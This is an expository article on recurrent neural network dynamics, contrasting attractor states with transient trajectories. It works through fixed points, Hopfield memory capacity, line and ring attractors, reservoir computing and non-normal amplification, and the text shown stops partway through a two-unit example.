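# Transient dynamics and attractor states: when the path of network activity is the representation

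## What does it mean for a network to settle, or to compute along the way?

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple units whose outputs feed back into the network as inputs, so its activity at one moment depends on its activity just before. Neuroscientists use these networks to model brain circuits, and engineers train them on speech, text and other sequences. Because of the feedback, the activity keeps changing after an input arrives, sometimes long after the input has ended. Researchers have two broad accounts of how this continuing activity computes. In the attractor account, the activity settles into a stable pattern, which is the answer. In the transient account, the activity carries the useful information while it is still changing, and the network may never settle. Both accounts are based on dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to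 a rule.

### States and the rule that changes them

Take a network of N units and list their activities at one moment as a vector x. This vector is the state of the network. A second vector, u, holds the external input, and a matrix W holds the connection strengths. Zhu and Rosenbaum (2023), in *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model*, set two versions of the update rule side by side. The version more common in neuroscience runs in continuous time:

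τ dx/dt = −x + f(Wx + u)

The term −x is a leak. Without any drive, each unit's activity decays towards zero at a pace set by the time constant τ. The other term is the drive: each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a function f, often an S-shaped one such as tanh, which keeps the result within bounds. In machine learning, time usually moves in steps, and the new state simply replaces the old one:

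x(n+1) = f(Wx(n) + u(n))

The state space has one axis per unit. A state is a point in that space, and a trajectory is the path the network follows from one state to the next. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) uses a pendulum to show what a state has to contain. The pendulum's state must include both position and velocity, because a pendulum at the bottom of its swing could be moving either way. Together they determine all its later motion, as long as nobody pushes it.

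Anyone who runs an artificial network can read its full state, but a brain's state is harder to measure. Experimenters typically count the spikes of the neurons they can record in short windows, such as 10 milliseconds, and treat the counts as the state. In *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, Khona and Fiete (2021) acknowledge that this leaves out ion channels, neurotransmitter levels, and input from the rest of the brain. The analyst has to assume that this input is steady during the period studied.

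### Fixed points and the Jacobian

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Under constant input, both versions of the rule have the same fixed points, the solutions of x* = f(Wx* + u). Analysts of trained networks tend to start with them because, as *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) explains, even a very nonlinear network behaves almost linearly near a fixed point, and linear systems are easy to understand.

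Suppose a small nudge δ moves the state from x* to x* + δ. To a first approximation, the nudge evolves as dδ/dt = Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entries give how a small change in one unit's activity alters the rate of change of another's. For the network above, J = (GW − I)/τ, where I is the identity matrix and G is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of f at each unit's current input. Along an eigenvector of J, the nudge grows or shrinks as e^(λt), where λ is the matching eigenvalue. If λ is complex, its imaginary part makes the state spiral, while its real part alone sets the rate of growth or decay. The fixed point is therefore stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, because all small nudges die away, and unstable if any eigenvalue has a positive real part.

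In discrete time the Jacobian is GW, and each step multiplies the nudge by it. After n steps the component along an eigenvector has changed by a factor of λ^n, which shrinks only if |λ| < 1. Zhu and Rosenbaum point out that a fixed point that is stable in discrete time is also stable in continuous time, but the converse does not always hold. For example, a unit that inhibits itself with weight −2, with f = tanh, τ = 1 and no input, has a continuous-time Jacobian of −3 at zero, so its activity returns smoothly to rest. In discrete time the same unit has a multiplier of −2 at zero, so every update overshoots and the unit ends up alternating indefinitely between about 0.96 and −0.96.

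The eigenvalue test applies only near the fixed point, and it is inconclusive when an eigenvalue is exactly on the boundary (real part zero, or size one). It also shows only whether a small disturbance eventually grows or decays, not how it behaves at first. Khona and Fiete mention networks dominated by inhibition whose only attractor is zero activity, but in which a disturbance can move the state considerably further from zero before it decays.

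### One unit, worked through

The smallest network that shows most of this is a single unit that strongly excites itself, with no input and τ = 1:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(2x)

Its fixed points satisfy x = tanh(2x), and zero is one of them. For small positive x, tanh(2x) is nearly 2x and therefore larger than x. For large x it is smaller than x, because tanh never exceeds 1. The curves y = x and y = tanh(2x) cross once in between, at x ≈ 0.957, and by symmetry again at x ≈ −0.957.

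With one unit, the Jacobian is a single number, the slope −1 + 2(1 − tanh²(2x)). At a fixed point tanh(2x) equals x, so the slope simplifies to −1 + 2(1 − x²). The slope is +1 at zero, so that point is unstable, and about −0.83 at ±0.957, so both outer points are stable.

If the unit starts at 0.1, the drive, tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.197, is bigger than the leak of 0.1, so activity rises. It reaches about 0.25 after one unit of time and 0.5 after two, then slows, passing 0.9 just before time five and approaching 0.957. If the unit starts at −0.6, activity falls, reaching about −0.78 after one unit of time, passing −0.9 at around 2.4 and approaching −0.957. If it starts at exactly zero, it stays there, though in any real device a little noise would push it to one side.

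If the self-excitation weight is 0.5 instead of 2, the only fixed point is zero, the slope there is −0.5, and all activity fades. A network can sustain activity only if feedback is stronger than the leak. Khona and Fiete treat strong positive feedback as the general principle behind such stable states in neural circuits.

An input moves the fixed points. If a constant input u is added inside the tanh, the lower stable point merges with the unstable one and both vanish once u passes roughly 0.53. A unit resting at the lower point then climbs toward the upper one. If the input lasts until x has crossed zero, the unit stays up after the input ends, so it works as a one-bit memory. *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits* (Miller, 2016) describes a two-unit circuit that behaves similarly. When only one of its units is active, a firing rate below 50 Hz decays to zero, while a rate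 above 50 Hz climbs to 100 Hz and persists.

With two or more units, a fixed point can also be a saddle, stable along some directions and unstable along others. Sussillo and Barak give a two-variable example, dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂. Its Jacobian at the origin has eigenvalues of about −1.37 and 0.37. Activity can therefore approach the origin along one direction and then leave along the other towards one of two stable points, (1, ½) or (−1, −½).

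### Attractors, basins and transients

Khona and Fiete define an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end up there. In the one-unit example, the basins are the positive and the negative numbers, and the unstable point at zero separates them. A more permissive definition by the mathematician John Milnor requires only that a randomly chosen starting state have some chance of ending in the set, and that no smaller closed set attract essentially the same starting states. Zero doesn't meet this definition either, because the only starting state that ends at zero is zero itself.

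An attractor can be a single point or a larger set of states. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) lists lines and rings of stable states, which can hold a graded quantity such as a direction, and limit cycles, which are closed loops that nearby trajectories approach and then follow repeatedly. Miller notes that two trajectories on the same loop keep a fixed difference in phase, so activity on the loop retains something about a trajectory's timing but not how far away it began. Attractors can also be chaotic. A network on a limit cycle has therefore settled in the sense that matters here, although its activity never stops.

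The transient is the part of a trajectory before it reaches an attractor. Where it ends is partly a matter of convention, because the trajectory approaches a stable point gradually. In the one-unit example, the remaining distance shrinks to a little over a third of its value every 1.2 units of time and never reaches zero. If the input keeps changing, the fixed points keep shifting, so the whole trajectory may be transient. Koch, Nandan and colleagues (2024), in *Biological computations*, regard this as normal for living systems, which continuously receive varying signals.

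### Where the meaning is

A readout turns network activity into an output. It may be part of the system or a decoder that an observer attaches to it. Vyas and colleagues write the usual linear form as y = Cx, where the matrix C takes weighted sums of the units' activity. Activity can normally change along some directions in state space without changing the output. If y = x₁ + x₂, for example, the output stays the same when the first unit's activity rises and the second's falls by the same amount. A steady output therefore doesn't show that the network has reached a steady state.

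Once a network has a readout, the two accounts differ on which part of its activity carries the meaning. On the attractor account it is the endpoint, so all paths that lead there are equivalent. If the sequence of states carries the meaning instead, as on the transient account, two paths can convey different things even if they end in the same place.

The single unit shows both. If it starts at 0.1 in one run and 0.6 in another, the activities after one unit of time are about 0.25 and 0.78, and a readout can easily distinguish the runs. By time ten the activities agree to within a thousandth, so only the fact that the start was positive can be recovered from a late readout. Discarding the size is the computation if the task is to report the sign of a noisy input, but if the size matters, the readout has to happen early.

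So one network can work in both ways. "Transient" describes where activity is in relation to an attractor, whereas "representation" means that the activity stands for something and that some process can draw on it. Khona and Fiete define a representation with attractors in mind, as an assignment of inputs to states that the system can reproducibly retrieve when cued. Neither term implies the other. The unit would pass through 0.25 on its way up and come to rest at 0.957 whether or not anything read its activity, so it takes separate tests to show that a path represents anything.

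The best-known version of the attractor account is Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), which identified the information stored in a network with its locally stable states. Miller credits Grossberg with pioneering work on the same idea. Maass, Natschläger and Markram gave the main statement of the transient account twenty years later, in *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States*. They compared a neural circuit to a liquid disturbed by falling pebbles. The liquid has a single attractor, the flat surface, but its ripples carry information about what fell in and when. They acknowledged special cases from 1995 and Herbert Jaeger's independent work of 2001, and the approach is now called reservoir computing. In neuroscience, *Computational significance of transient dynamics in cortical networks* (2008) went further and argued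 that in many situations the transient, as activity hops between attractors, matters more than the attractor finally reached.

Maass and colleagues argued against relying on endpoints partly because a network needs 1,024 attractors to store ten bits about past inputs, and because convergence takes time that a fast-changing input may not allow. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) adds that attractor mechanisms cannot remember sequences of past inputs. But a strong argument for attractors is that they resist noise. Khona and Fiete stress that the dynamics pull a corrupted state back to the nearest stored one. Transient dynamics may not correct such errors. Maass and colleagues accept a version of this constraint. A network's transient responses must differ for inputs that differ in ways that matter, but they must not be chaotic, or tiny disturbances would swamp the signal.

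Koch and colleagues also object that attractors can make a system less responsive, using an example from outside the brain. Epithelial cells steer by a chemical signal. In a model where this signal flips a two-state molecular switch, the cell keeps moving in the same direction after the signal disappears, but in simulations it stayed locked to that direction unless a later signal was about seven times stronger. The one-bit memory described above has the same drawback, because the stability that protects the stored bit also resists the next input. The example counts against a switch with a high barrier between its two states, but it is weaker evidence against attractors in general, because even a small input can move activity along a line or ring of stable states.

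## How does an attractor network store and recover meaning?

For a network to give its answers as stable states, its connection weights must make the right states stable. Hopfield's 1982 paper gave a simple rule for setting these weights. The resulting memory retrieves items by their content, so part of an item is enough to recover the rest. In Hopfield's example, an ideal memory would recover the journal reference for a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier from just the year and a misspelling of Wannier.

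### Hopfield's network

Hopfield gave each unit the value 0 or 1. The algebra is simpler with −1 and 1, and by Hopfield's reckoning that version also stores twice as much at the same accuracy. A pattern is then a list of N such values, one per unit. To store P patterns, set the weight between units i and j to

w_ij = Σ p_i p_j, with w_ii = 0

where the sum runs over the P patterns. Each pattern adds 1 to the weight if the two units agree in it and subtracts 1 if they disagree. This is a Hebbian rule, after Donald Hebb's proposal that joint activity of two neurons changes the connection between them. The weights are the same in both directions.

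Recall starts with the network in some state s, and randomly chosen units then update one at a time. A unit's field is the weighted sum of the other units' values, h_i = Σ w_ij s_j. The unit becomes 1 if its field is positive, becomes −1 if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero. Hopfield avoided updating all units at once because there was no evidence that the brain has a global clock to synchronize them.

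Hopfield then defined a quantity called the energy:

E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

When unit i changes by Δs_i, the energy changes by −Δs_i h_i. A unit only changes towards the sign of its field, so Δs_i and h_i have the same sign and the energy falls. Because every change lowers the energy and there are only 2^N states, the network must eventually stop at a state where no single flip would lower the energy. During recall, the network descends in this way into the energy valley around a memory.

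The proof requires symmetric weights, but real synapses need not be symmetric. In Hopfield's simulations of 30 units with random asymmetric weights, the network still usually reached a stable state, but it sometimes alternated between states or wandered chaotically within a small region.

### Four units, one memory

Store the single pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). The rule gives a weight of 1 between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and −1 between all other pairs. Now flip the first unit, so that the network starts at (−1, 1, −1, −1). The field on unit 1 is

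h₁ = (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3

This is positive, so unit 1 returns to 1 and the energy drops from 0 to −6. The fields on the other three units are 1, −1 and −1, which match their current values, so those units don't change even if they are updated first. The network therefore recovers the pattern whatever the order of updates.

Flipping the first two units gives (−1, −1, −1, −1), where the energy is 2 and all four fields equal 1. If unit 1 or 2 updates first, the network is then one flip away from the stored pattern and recovers it. If unit 3 or 4 updates first, the network ends at the pattern's mirror image, (−1, −1, 1, 1). The weights depend only on products of values, so a pattern's mirror image is always as stable as the pattern. Of the 16 possible states, five always lead to the stored pattern, five always lead to its mirror image, and six can lead to either, depending on which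 unit updates first.

### How many memories fit

When a network stores more than one pattern in its weights, the patterns interfere. Suppose a network of N units stores P patterns and is exactly at one of them. That pattern contributes about N to the field on each unit, which pushes the unit toward its stored state. The other patterns together add noise with a standard deviation of about √(PN), so the signal-to-noise ratio is about √(N/P). At 0.14 patterns per unit, the ratio is about 2.7, and the noise is strong enough to flip roughly 0.4% of the units.

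Those wrong units then disturb others, and the noise argument can't be used to work out where that ends. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) worked this out in *Storing infinite numbers of patterns in a spin-glass model of neural networks*, using methods from the physics of disordered magnets. In their longer paper, *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), they found that the error in the settled state stays below 1.5% up to a load of about 0.14 patterns per unit, where the memory states vanish all at once. Later calculations give a critical load of 0.1379 or 0.1382, depending on the approximation, and Stojnic (2024) obtained both values by a different method in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*. For perfect recall, a network of N units can store only about N/(2 ln N) patterns, so a network of 1,000 units could hold about 72 without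 error, compared with 138 if a few wrong units are acceptable.

Recall becomes less reliable well before the collapse. Amit and colleagues found that the memories are the lowest-energy states only at loads below 0.05. At higher loads they are still valleys, but other valleys are deeper. The network can also stop in valleys that match no memory. When Hopfield started 30-unit networks holding five patterns from random states, about 85% of runs ended at a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10% ended at stable states with no obvious meaning. The threshold is sharp only in very large networks. With 100 units and 15 patterns, about half the memories survived with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to quite different states.

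Networks with other weight rules can store far more patterns. *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (Stojnic, 2026) reviews networks whose energy uses higher powers of the match between state and pattern. With power p instead of the usual 2, capacity grows as N^(p−1), where N is the number of neurons. If an exponential replaces the power, capacity grows exponentially with N. It is less clear how neurons would implement such rules.

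### Lines and rings of stable states

Separate valleys suit a list of alternatives, such as names or faces, but not a quantity that can take any value within a range, such as eye position. To keep the eyes still between movements, the brain has to hold a signal for their current position. Persistent activity in the brainstem and cerebellum holds this signal, and Seung's *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (1996) proposed that this activity forms a line of fixed points.

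Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

The brackets turn negative values into zero. Each unit receives a constant drive of 1 and inhibits the other. As long as both activities lie between 0 and 1, both right-hand sides equal 1 − x₁ − x₂, so every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 is a fixed point. The Jacobian has eigenvalues −2 and 0, so the sum of the activities returns quickly to 1 after a disturbance. The difference d = x₁ − x₂ stays at whatever value it has, so it can serve as the memory.

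The same property makes the network an integrator. An input I that raises the first unit's drive and lowers the second's by the same amount changes the difference d at the rate dd/dt = 2I. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), an input of 0.1 lasting two units of time moves the state to (0.7, 0.3), where it remains after the input ends. Half the input for twice as long has the same effect.

A ring attractor stores and recovers an angle, such as an animal's heading. We can picture its neurons in a circle, ordered by the heading each one prefers. Neighbours excite each other, and broad inhibition across the circle allows only one bump of activity to survive. Because the connections depend only on the angle between two neurons, the bump is equally stable everywhere on the circle, and its position represents the heading. *CANNs* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for such models, notes that a local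 input can move the bump anywhere and that the bump stays at its last position when the input disappears. The fruit fly has a circuit of this kind. Yad and Nabila (2026) summarise the evidence in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*. One class of neurons carries a bump that follows the fly's heading and persists in darkness, and another class shifts the bump when the fly turns.

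### The fine-tuning problem

The network can hold a graded value only if one eigenvalue is exactly zero. If the mutual inhibition in the two-unit network is 1% weaker, at 0.99 instead of 1, the difference follows dd/dt = −0.01d and the stored value decays towards zero. With a time constant of 100 milliseconds for each unit, about 63% of it is gone after ten seconds. If the inhibition is 1% stronger, the difference grows until one unit silences the other, and the network stores one bit instead of a graded value.

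Ring attractors break in a similar way. Ságodi and colleagues added small random changes to the weights of a six-neuron ring attractor and found that the continuous ring collapsed to between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points. Stable points and saddles alternate around such a ring, and the bump of activity drifts to the nearest stable point. With six evenly spaced stable points, a stored angle could eventually be wrong by up to 30 degrees.

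Yad and Nabila measured the effect in simulated networks that they built on the reconstructed wiring of four flies and trained to hold a heading. After 40 time steps the networks were off by 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. Scaling all the weights up or down by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Adding noise during training made the networks less sensitive to changes in the weights but also less precise. The strongest noise reduced the error after a 5% cut in the weights from 67 to 22 degrees, but raised the error without the cut from 0.6 to 21 degrees.

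Even with perfect weights, noise would make the stored value wander. *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-memory Recurrent Networks* (2026) separates this diffusion from the drift caused by defects in the weights. In the two-unit example, noise in the sum dies away, but the network integrates noise in the difference just as it integrates input.

A broken continuous attractor can still be useful. Ságodi and colleagues show that after a small enough change to the weights, a slow path of the same shape remains close to the original line or ring and still attracts nearby activity. They call this path a ghost of the original attractor. The average error after time t is at most t multiplied by the fastest drift speed on the path. If the drift never exceeds half a degree per second, a stored heading is still accurate to within five degrees after ten seconds, which may be enough for an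 animal. Strictly speaking, though, activity that drifts along such a path is a slow transient. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, similarly reinterpret a well-known "line attractor" in a trained decision network as a slow path to a stable fixed point.

### What settling buys and what it costs

The main benefit of an attractor network is error correction. In Hopfield's 30-unit networks with five memories, a starting state that differed from the nearest memory in five units or fewer led back to that memory more than 90% of the time. When the starting state differed in 12 units, it did so 20% of the time, twice the chance rate. Line and ring attractors correct less because they remove only the noise that pushes activity off the line or ring.

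Settling also makes the network easy to read. Its state stays the same once it has settled, so it can be read at any later time. A single fixed decoder is enough because each memory always appears as the same pattern. If (1, 1, −1, −1) stands for "left", a readout with fixed weights can recognise it without information about when the cue arrived or how badly it was damaged.

One drawback of attractor networks is that they take time to settle. Hopfield's 30-unit random networks took about four times the average interval between a unit's updates, and a network that starts near the edge of a basin can take much longer.

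The network also loses the order of its inputs. In the two-unit integrator, a positive pulse followed by an equal negative one leaves the same state as the two pulses in reverse order. Hopfield tried to store order by adding asymmetric weights that pushed the network from each memory to the next, but he could not get sequences longer than four states, and the network didn't follow even those faithfully.

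Like the one-bit memory, a settled Hopfield network is hard to move. At the stored pattern of the four-unit example, each unit is held in place by a field of 3, so an outside input must exceed 3 to flip it. If only one unit flips, the network reverses the change as soon as the input ends. Real neurons have mechanisms that help them leave such states. Fakhoury and colleagues describe a model of visual cortex with one of these, spike-frequency adaptation, in which a neuron's recent activity reduces its response. Adaptation lets activity fade after an image has gone, but it also removes the permanence that made the attractor a good memory.

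### Recall in passing

The collapse at 0.138 patterns per unit concerns the network's stable states. *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* reports that above this load, activity in simulated networks still somewhat resembled the stored patterns, but with too many errors for meaningful retrieval. Clark (2026), in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, argues that the failure looks so abrupt because researchers have focused on where the activity ends up.

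A network can move closer to a stored pattern even when that pattern is not a stable state. Suppose a very large network of ±1 units has a load α of 0.2, well above capacity, so its stored patterns are not stable. If 75% of its units initially match one of these patterns, the overlap m, the share of units that match minus the share that do not, is 0.5. Each unit's field, divided by N, combines a signal of m towards the correct value with random interference of standard deviation √α. If all units update once together, the new overlap is erf(m/√(2α)), where erf is the error function. This gives 0.74, so 87% of the units are now correct. For small overlaps, the formula gives an improvement whenever α is below 2/π, or about 0.64. Clark traces this threshold to a 1987 paper by Gardner and colleagues. Horner and colleagues saw the same effect in 1989, but they described it as "not very efficient"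 and did not pursue it.

Clark followed the whole course of recall. The units had graded activity and Hebbian weights, and they obeyed the continuous-time rule, simulated in small steps. Each run started from a mixture of one stored pattern and random noise, ranging from all noise to all pattern. To analyse infinitely large networks, Clark used dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the full network with one typical unit that receives random input and delayed feedback from its own past activity. A computer adjusts the statistics of that input until they agree with the unit's behaviour. The predictions closely matched simulations of 20,000 units. In this version of the model, stable memories disappear at a load of about 0.13.

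Below that load, the network settled into stable recall if it started within the memory's basin of attraction. If it started outside the basin, it first moved closer to the memory and then slowly away from it. Above capacity, this happened from every starting point. The network's overlap with the memory rose quickly, often to a high value, and then decayed much more slowly.

Clark summarised these runs in "transient-recovery curves", which show the highest overlap the network reaches at any time for each starting overlap. Below capacity, the curve has a flat stretch because all starts inside the basin end at the same state. Above capacity, the flat stretch disappears, but the curve as a whole shifts smoothly as the load increases, with no sudden drop in the best recall available. Networks with three-way and five-way interactions between units also recalled patterns transiently, but they needed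 higher starting overlaps, especially those with five-way interactions.

The energy fell fast while the overlap was rising and then very slowly while the overlap decayed, which explains the timing. Clark concludes that slow regions remain near the stored patterns after the valleys are gone.

In Clark's simulations, the activity was for a while closer to the right memory than either the cue or the state it was heading toward. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that only the endpoint matters, which implies that an overloaded network has lost its memories and that a cue outside the basin has failed.

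However, a downstream circuit can use this information only if it reads the activity at the right time. Above capacity, the best time is almost immediate for very good cues and latest for middling ones, and the circuit may have no information about cue quality. The slow decay allows some error in timing. Clark also found the peak by comparing the activity with the stored pattern, which a downstream circuit could not do, and the simulations contained no noise. They show that the information is present along the way, but not whether any circuit uses it. The attractor account is still relevant, because the slow regions come from the same weights that create stable memories at lower loads.

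Hopfield's original paper contained a hint of this. He stored 500 patterns in 100 units, far too many for any of the memories tested to be stable. Yet he could usually tell a stored pattern from a new one by how many units changed in the first moments, because new patterns caused faster change. More recent work, which Clark attributes to Del Gaudio and colleagues, combines the two kinds of recall. In their model, the weights keep changing by a Hebbian rule while the activity passes near a memory, which creates a stable state where there was only a slow region.

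## How can activity that fades away hold a memory?

The networks in Clark's simulations stored memories in their connection weights, and their activity only recalled them temporarily. Fading activity can also hold a memory itself. For a while, a decoder can recover recent inputs from the activity, much as someone could work out from ripples in water that pebbles had recently fallen in. The weights need not store anything about the input beforehand and can even be random.

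Reservoir computing uses fading activity as memory. A signal drives a recurrent network with fixed random weights, called the reservoir, and training changes only the readout. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (Enel, Procyk and colleagues, 2016) traces the approach to a 1995 model by Dominey and colleagues, in which the prefrontal cortex was the random network and the striatum, a deeper brain region, was the readout. Maass and colleagues later built the liquid state machine, a version made of spiking neurons. Jaeger's echo state network has simpler units and was meant mainly for engineering.

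### A random network and a trained readout

In a liquid state machine, the recurrent network turns the history of the input into a current state x(t), and the readout turns x(t) into the output y(t). The readout has no memory of its own, so x(t) must contain all the information about past input needed to compute y(t).

Maass and colleagues set two conditions. The network must have the separation property, meaning that inputs that differ in relevant ways lead to different states. The readout must have the approximation property, meaning that it can turn those states into the desired outputs. If both hold, such machines can approximate, to any precision, any computation that has fading memory and treats an input the same way whenever it arrives. A computation has fading memory if a limited stretch of recent input, known to limited precision, determines the output to a given precision. The theorem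 holds under idealized conditions and doesn't limit the number of neurons, so Maass and colleagues also tested small circuits.

Maass and colleagues fed a one-second train of spikes into a random circuit of 135 simulated neurons. Each of the train's four 250-millisecond segments was a noisy copy of one of two templates, with every spike shifted by a few milliseconds. The researchers fitted four linear readouts to identify, at the end of the second, which template each segment had come from. They used 1,000 examples for fitting and 500 new ones for testing. The readouts could identify segments from several hundred milliseconds earlier, even though later segments had since driven the same neurons and the readouts integrated activity over only about 30 milliseconds.

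The memory depended on the wiring. The circuit did badly on the second-to-last segment without recurrent connections, and also with too many long-range connections, which made it nearly chaotic. The memory also depended on the synapses, whose strength in this model changed with recent use. When Maass and colleagues replaced them with synapses of constant strength, the circuit lost much of its information about every segment except the last. Part of the memory was therefore in the synapses, and a recording of the spikes at any one moment would miss it.

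Extra connections within the circuit pushed the states for different inputs further apart, but also separated the states for two noisy copies of the same input. Adding separate circuits of 135 neurons with few connections worked better because it moved the states for different inputs apart without magnifying the noise.

The echo state network shows more plainly why a random network is useful. Jaeger (2001), in *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, drove 100 randomly connected units with a sine wave and trained the network to output half the wave's seventh power. Each unit produced a differently distorted version of the wave. Jaeger ran the network for 300 steps, discarded the first 100, and used linear regression to find the weighted sum of units, called a readout, that best matched the target. On new data the mean squared error was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.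 Training didn't change the weights inside the network, so several readouts can use the same network for different tasks at once.

### Losing the starting state

Jaeger discarded the first 100 steps because the activity still depended on the network's starting state. In a reservoir, this dependence must disappear. A reservoir has the echo state property if its current state depends only on the history of its input. Two copies that start in different states and receive the same input must then converge to the same trajectory.

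The self-exciting unit described earlier fails this test. Jaeger uses the same weight of 2 in discrete time:

x(n+1) = tanh(2x(n) + u(n+1))

Without input, the unit's final state depends on its starting state. But if the input always lies between 3 and 4, the tanh is nearly flat over the unit's whole operating range, so each update shrinks the difference between two copies of the unit with different starting states by at least 16%. The unit then has echo states. Whether a network has a fading memory therefore depends on its inputs as well as its weights.

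For a network of tanh units, Jaeger gives two checks. The network certainly has echo states if the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W can stretch any vector, is below 1. If zero input is possible, the network certainly lacks echo states when the spectral radius, the size of W's largest eigenvalue, is above 1. When neither condition holds, echo states are not guaranteed, but in Jaeger's experience networks have them even when the spectral radius is only slightly below 1.

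### How many past inputs fit

Jaeger also worked out how much such a network can remember. The input is a sequence of independent random numbers, and for each delay k, a separate linear readout is trained to reproduce the input from k steps ago. The readout's score is the squared correlation between its output and the true value, which is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for none. Jaeger's *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks* defines the memory capacity as the sum of these scores over all delays, and states that a network of N units has a capacity of at most N.

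A linear readout can only combine the N activities, which are equivalent to at most N uncorrelated signals. The score at a given delay is the sum of the squared correlations between that past input and each signal. For any one signal, the squared correlations over all delays add up to at most 1, because the past inputs are independent and together can't explain more than all of the signal's variance. With N signals, the total score over all delays is therefore at most N.

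In a linear network, past inputs are the only source of activity, so they explain all of it. The capacity is exactly N unless the activity of some units is a weighted sum of the activity of others. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024) state in *Memory of Recurrent Networks* that the capacity equals the number of linearly independent vectors among v, Wv, W²v and so on up to W^(N−1)v, where v is the vector of input weights. Random linear networks almost always reach N. A nonlinear network usually falls short because some of its variance reflects powers and products of past inputs. These don't count as linear memory, although a task such as Jaeger's seventh power requires them.

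A delay line reaches the limit in the simplest way. Its first unit copies the input, and every other unit copies the previous activity of the unit before it. After the inputs 5, 2 and 7, a line of three units holds (7, 2, 5). If the current input counts as delay zero, as it does for Ballarin and colleagues, a line of N units has a score of 1 at delays 0 through N − 1 and 0 at all longer delays. Each input stays in the line for N steps even though every eigenvalue of the connection matrix is zero, which normally suggests that activity vanishes at once.

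Other linear networks spread the same total differently. The tutorial describes a 400-unit network with a spectral radius of 0.999, in which traces of the input lasted well beyond 400 steps. But old inputs were still reverberating when new ones arrived, so the score was only about 0.5 even for the most recent input.

Small inputs make a tanh network behave more linearly, which lengthens its memory. In Jaeger's 20-unit network with input weights of ±0.1, the readout for a delay of 20 steps had a mean squared error of 0.12, worse than the 0.083 that a constant output of zero would give. With weights of ±0.001, the error fell to 0.0063, so the readout recovered more than 90% of the variance. This improvement was possible because the simulation had no noise to mask such weak inputs.

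Rounding errors in a computer can reduce a network's measured memory capacity. A random linear network of N units should have a capacity of N, but in the tutorial a network of 400 units had a measured capacity of only about 120. Ballarin and colleagues show that many published estimates fell short of N for similar numerical reasons, and their own algorithms recover the full value. They conclude that much of the work on choosing weights to maximise linear memory was trying to improve a capacity that was already at its maximum. This is mathematically correct, but noise in neurons is far larger than rounding error, so a downstream circuit would also lose any old input that a computer loses to rounding. N is therefore an upper limit, and a useful memory needs traces large enough to stand out from noise.

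### Activity that grows before it fades

One way to keep a trace large is to amplify it before it decays. Bondanelli and Ostojic (2018), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, review a criterion that shows when a stable network can do this. They consider a linear network with no further input:

dr/dt = −r + Jr

Here r lists how far each unit is from its resting activity, and J is the matrix of connection strengths, so the Jacobian is J − I. A brief input sets the starting state. The length of r, written ‖r‖, is the distance from rest. Its square changes at the rate

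d‖r‖²/dt = 2rᵀ(−r + Jr) = 2(rᵀJr − ‖r‖²)

Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (J − Jᵀ)/2. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing to rᵀJr because its entries cancel in pairs. The relative growth rate of the length is therefore

(1/‖r‖) d‖r‖/dt = rᵀSr/‖r‖² − 1

The fraction on the right depends only on the direction of r. It is largest when r points along the leading eigenvector of S, where it equals the largest eigenvalue of S. If this eigenvalue exceeds 1, an input in that direction grows at first. Otherwise, the length of r cannot grow from any state, so no input is amplified.

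This growth doesn't have to make the network unstable. The network is stable if the eigenvalues of J all have real parts below 1. These eigenvalues determine whether activity eventually decays, while those of S determine whether it can grow at a given instant. If J is symmetric, as in Hopfield's network, then S = J, so the symmetry that guaranteed settling in his model also rules out this kind of amplification around a stable state.

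The eigenvectors also show how activity can grow before it fades. If they are orthogonal, the network is normal, and the squared length of the activity vector is the sum of its squared components along them. Each component decays, so the length must decay too. If the eigenvectors are not orthogonal, the network is non-normal, and two large components can point in nearly opposite directions and almost cancel at the start. When one decays faster than the other, they cancel less and the length increases, even though both components are shrinking.

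A non-normal network does not always amplify its inputs. In a large network with independent random weights of mean zero and variance g²/N, the eigenvalues of J fill a disc of radius g, so the network is stable when the gain g is below 1. The largest eigenvalue of S is √2 times g, so amplification requires g to be above 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though the network is non-normal at every gain. Between 0.71 and 1, the network is stable and amplifies some inputs. Bondanelli and Ostojic estimate that activity starts to grow immediately along at most about a tenth of the independent input directions. They also note that this range of gains is close to instability, where all activity becomes slow.

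### Two units and one connection

Networks with structured weights can amplify activity strongly without being close to instability. The smallest example has two units and a single connection of strength 6 from unit 2 to unit 1:

dr₁/dt = −r₁ + 6r₂

dr₂/dt = −r₂

The symmetric part of J has 0 on the diagonal and 3 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 3 and −3. The larger is above 1, so the network meets the criterion, even though both eigenvalues of the Jacobian are −1, which alone would suggest simple decay. Any connection stronger than 2 meets the criterion.

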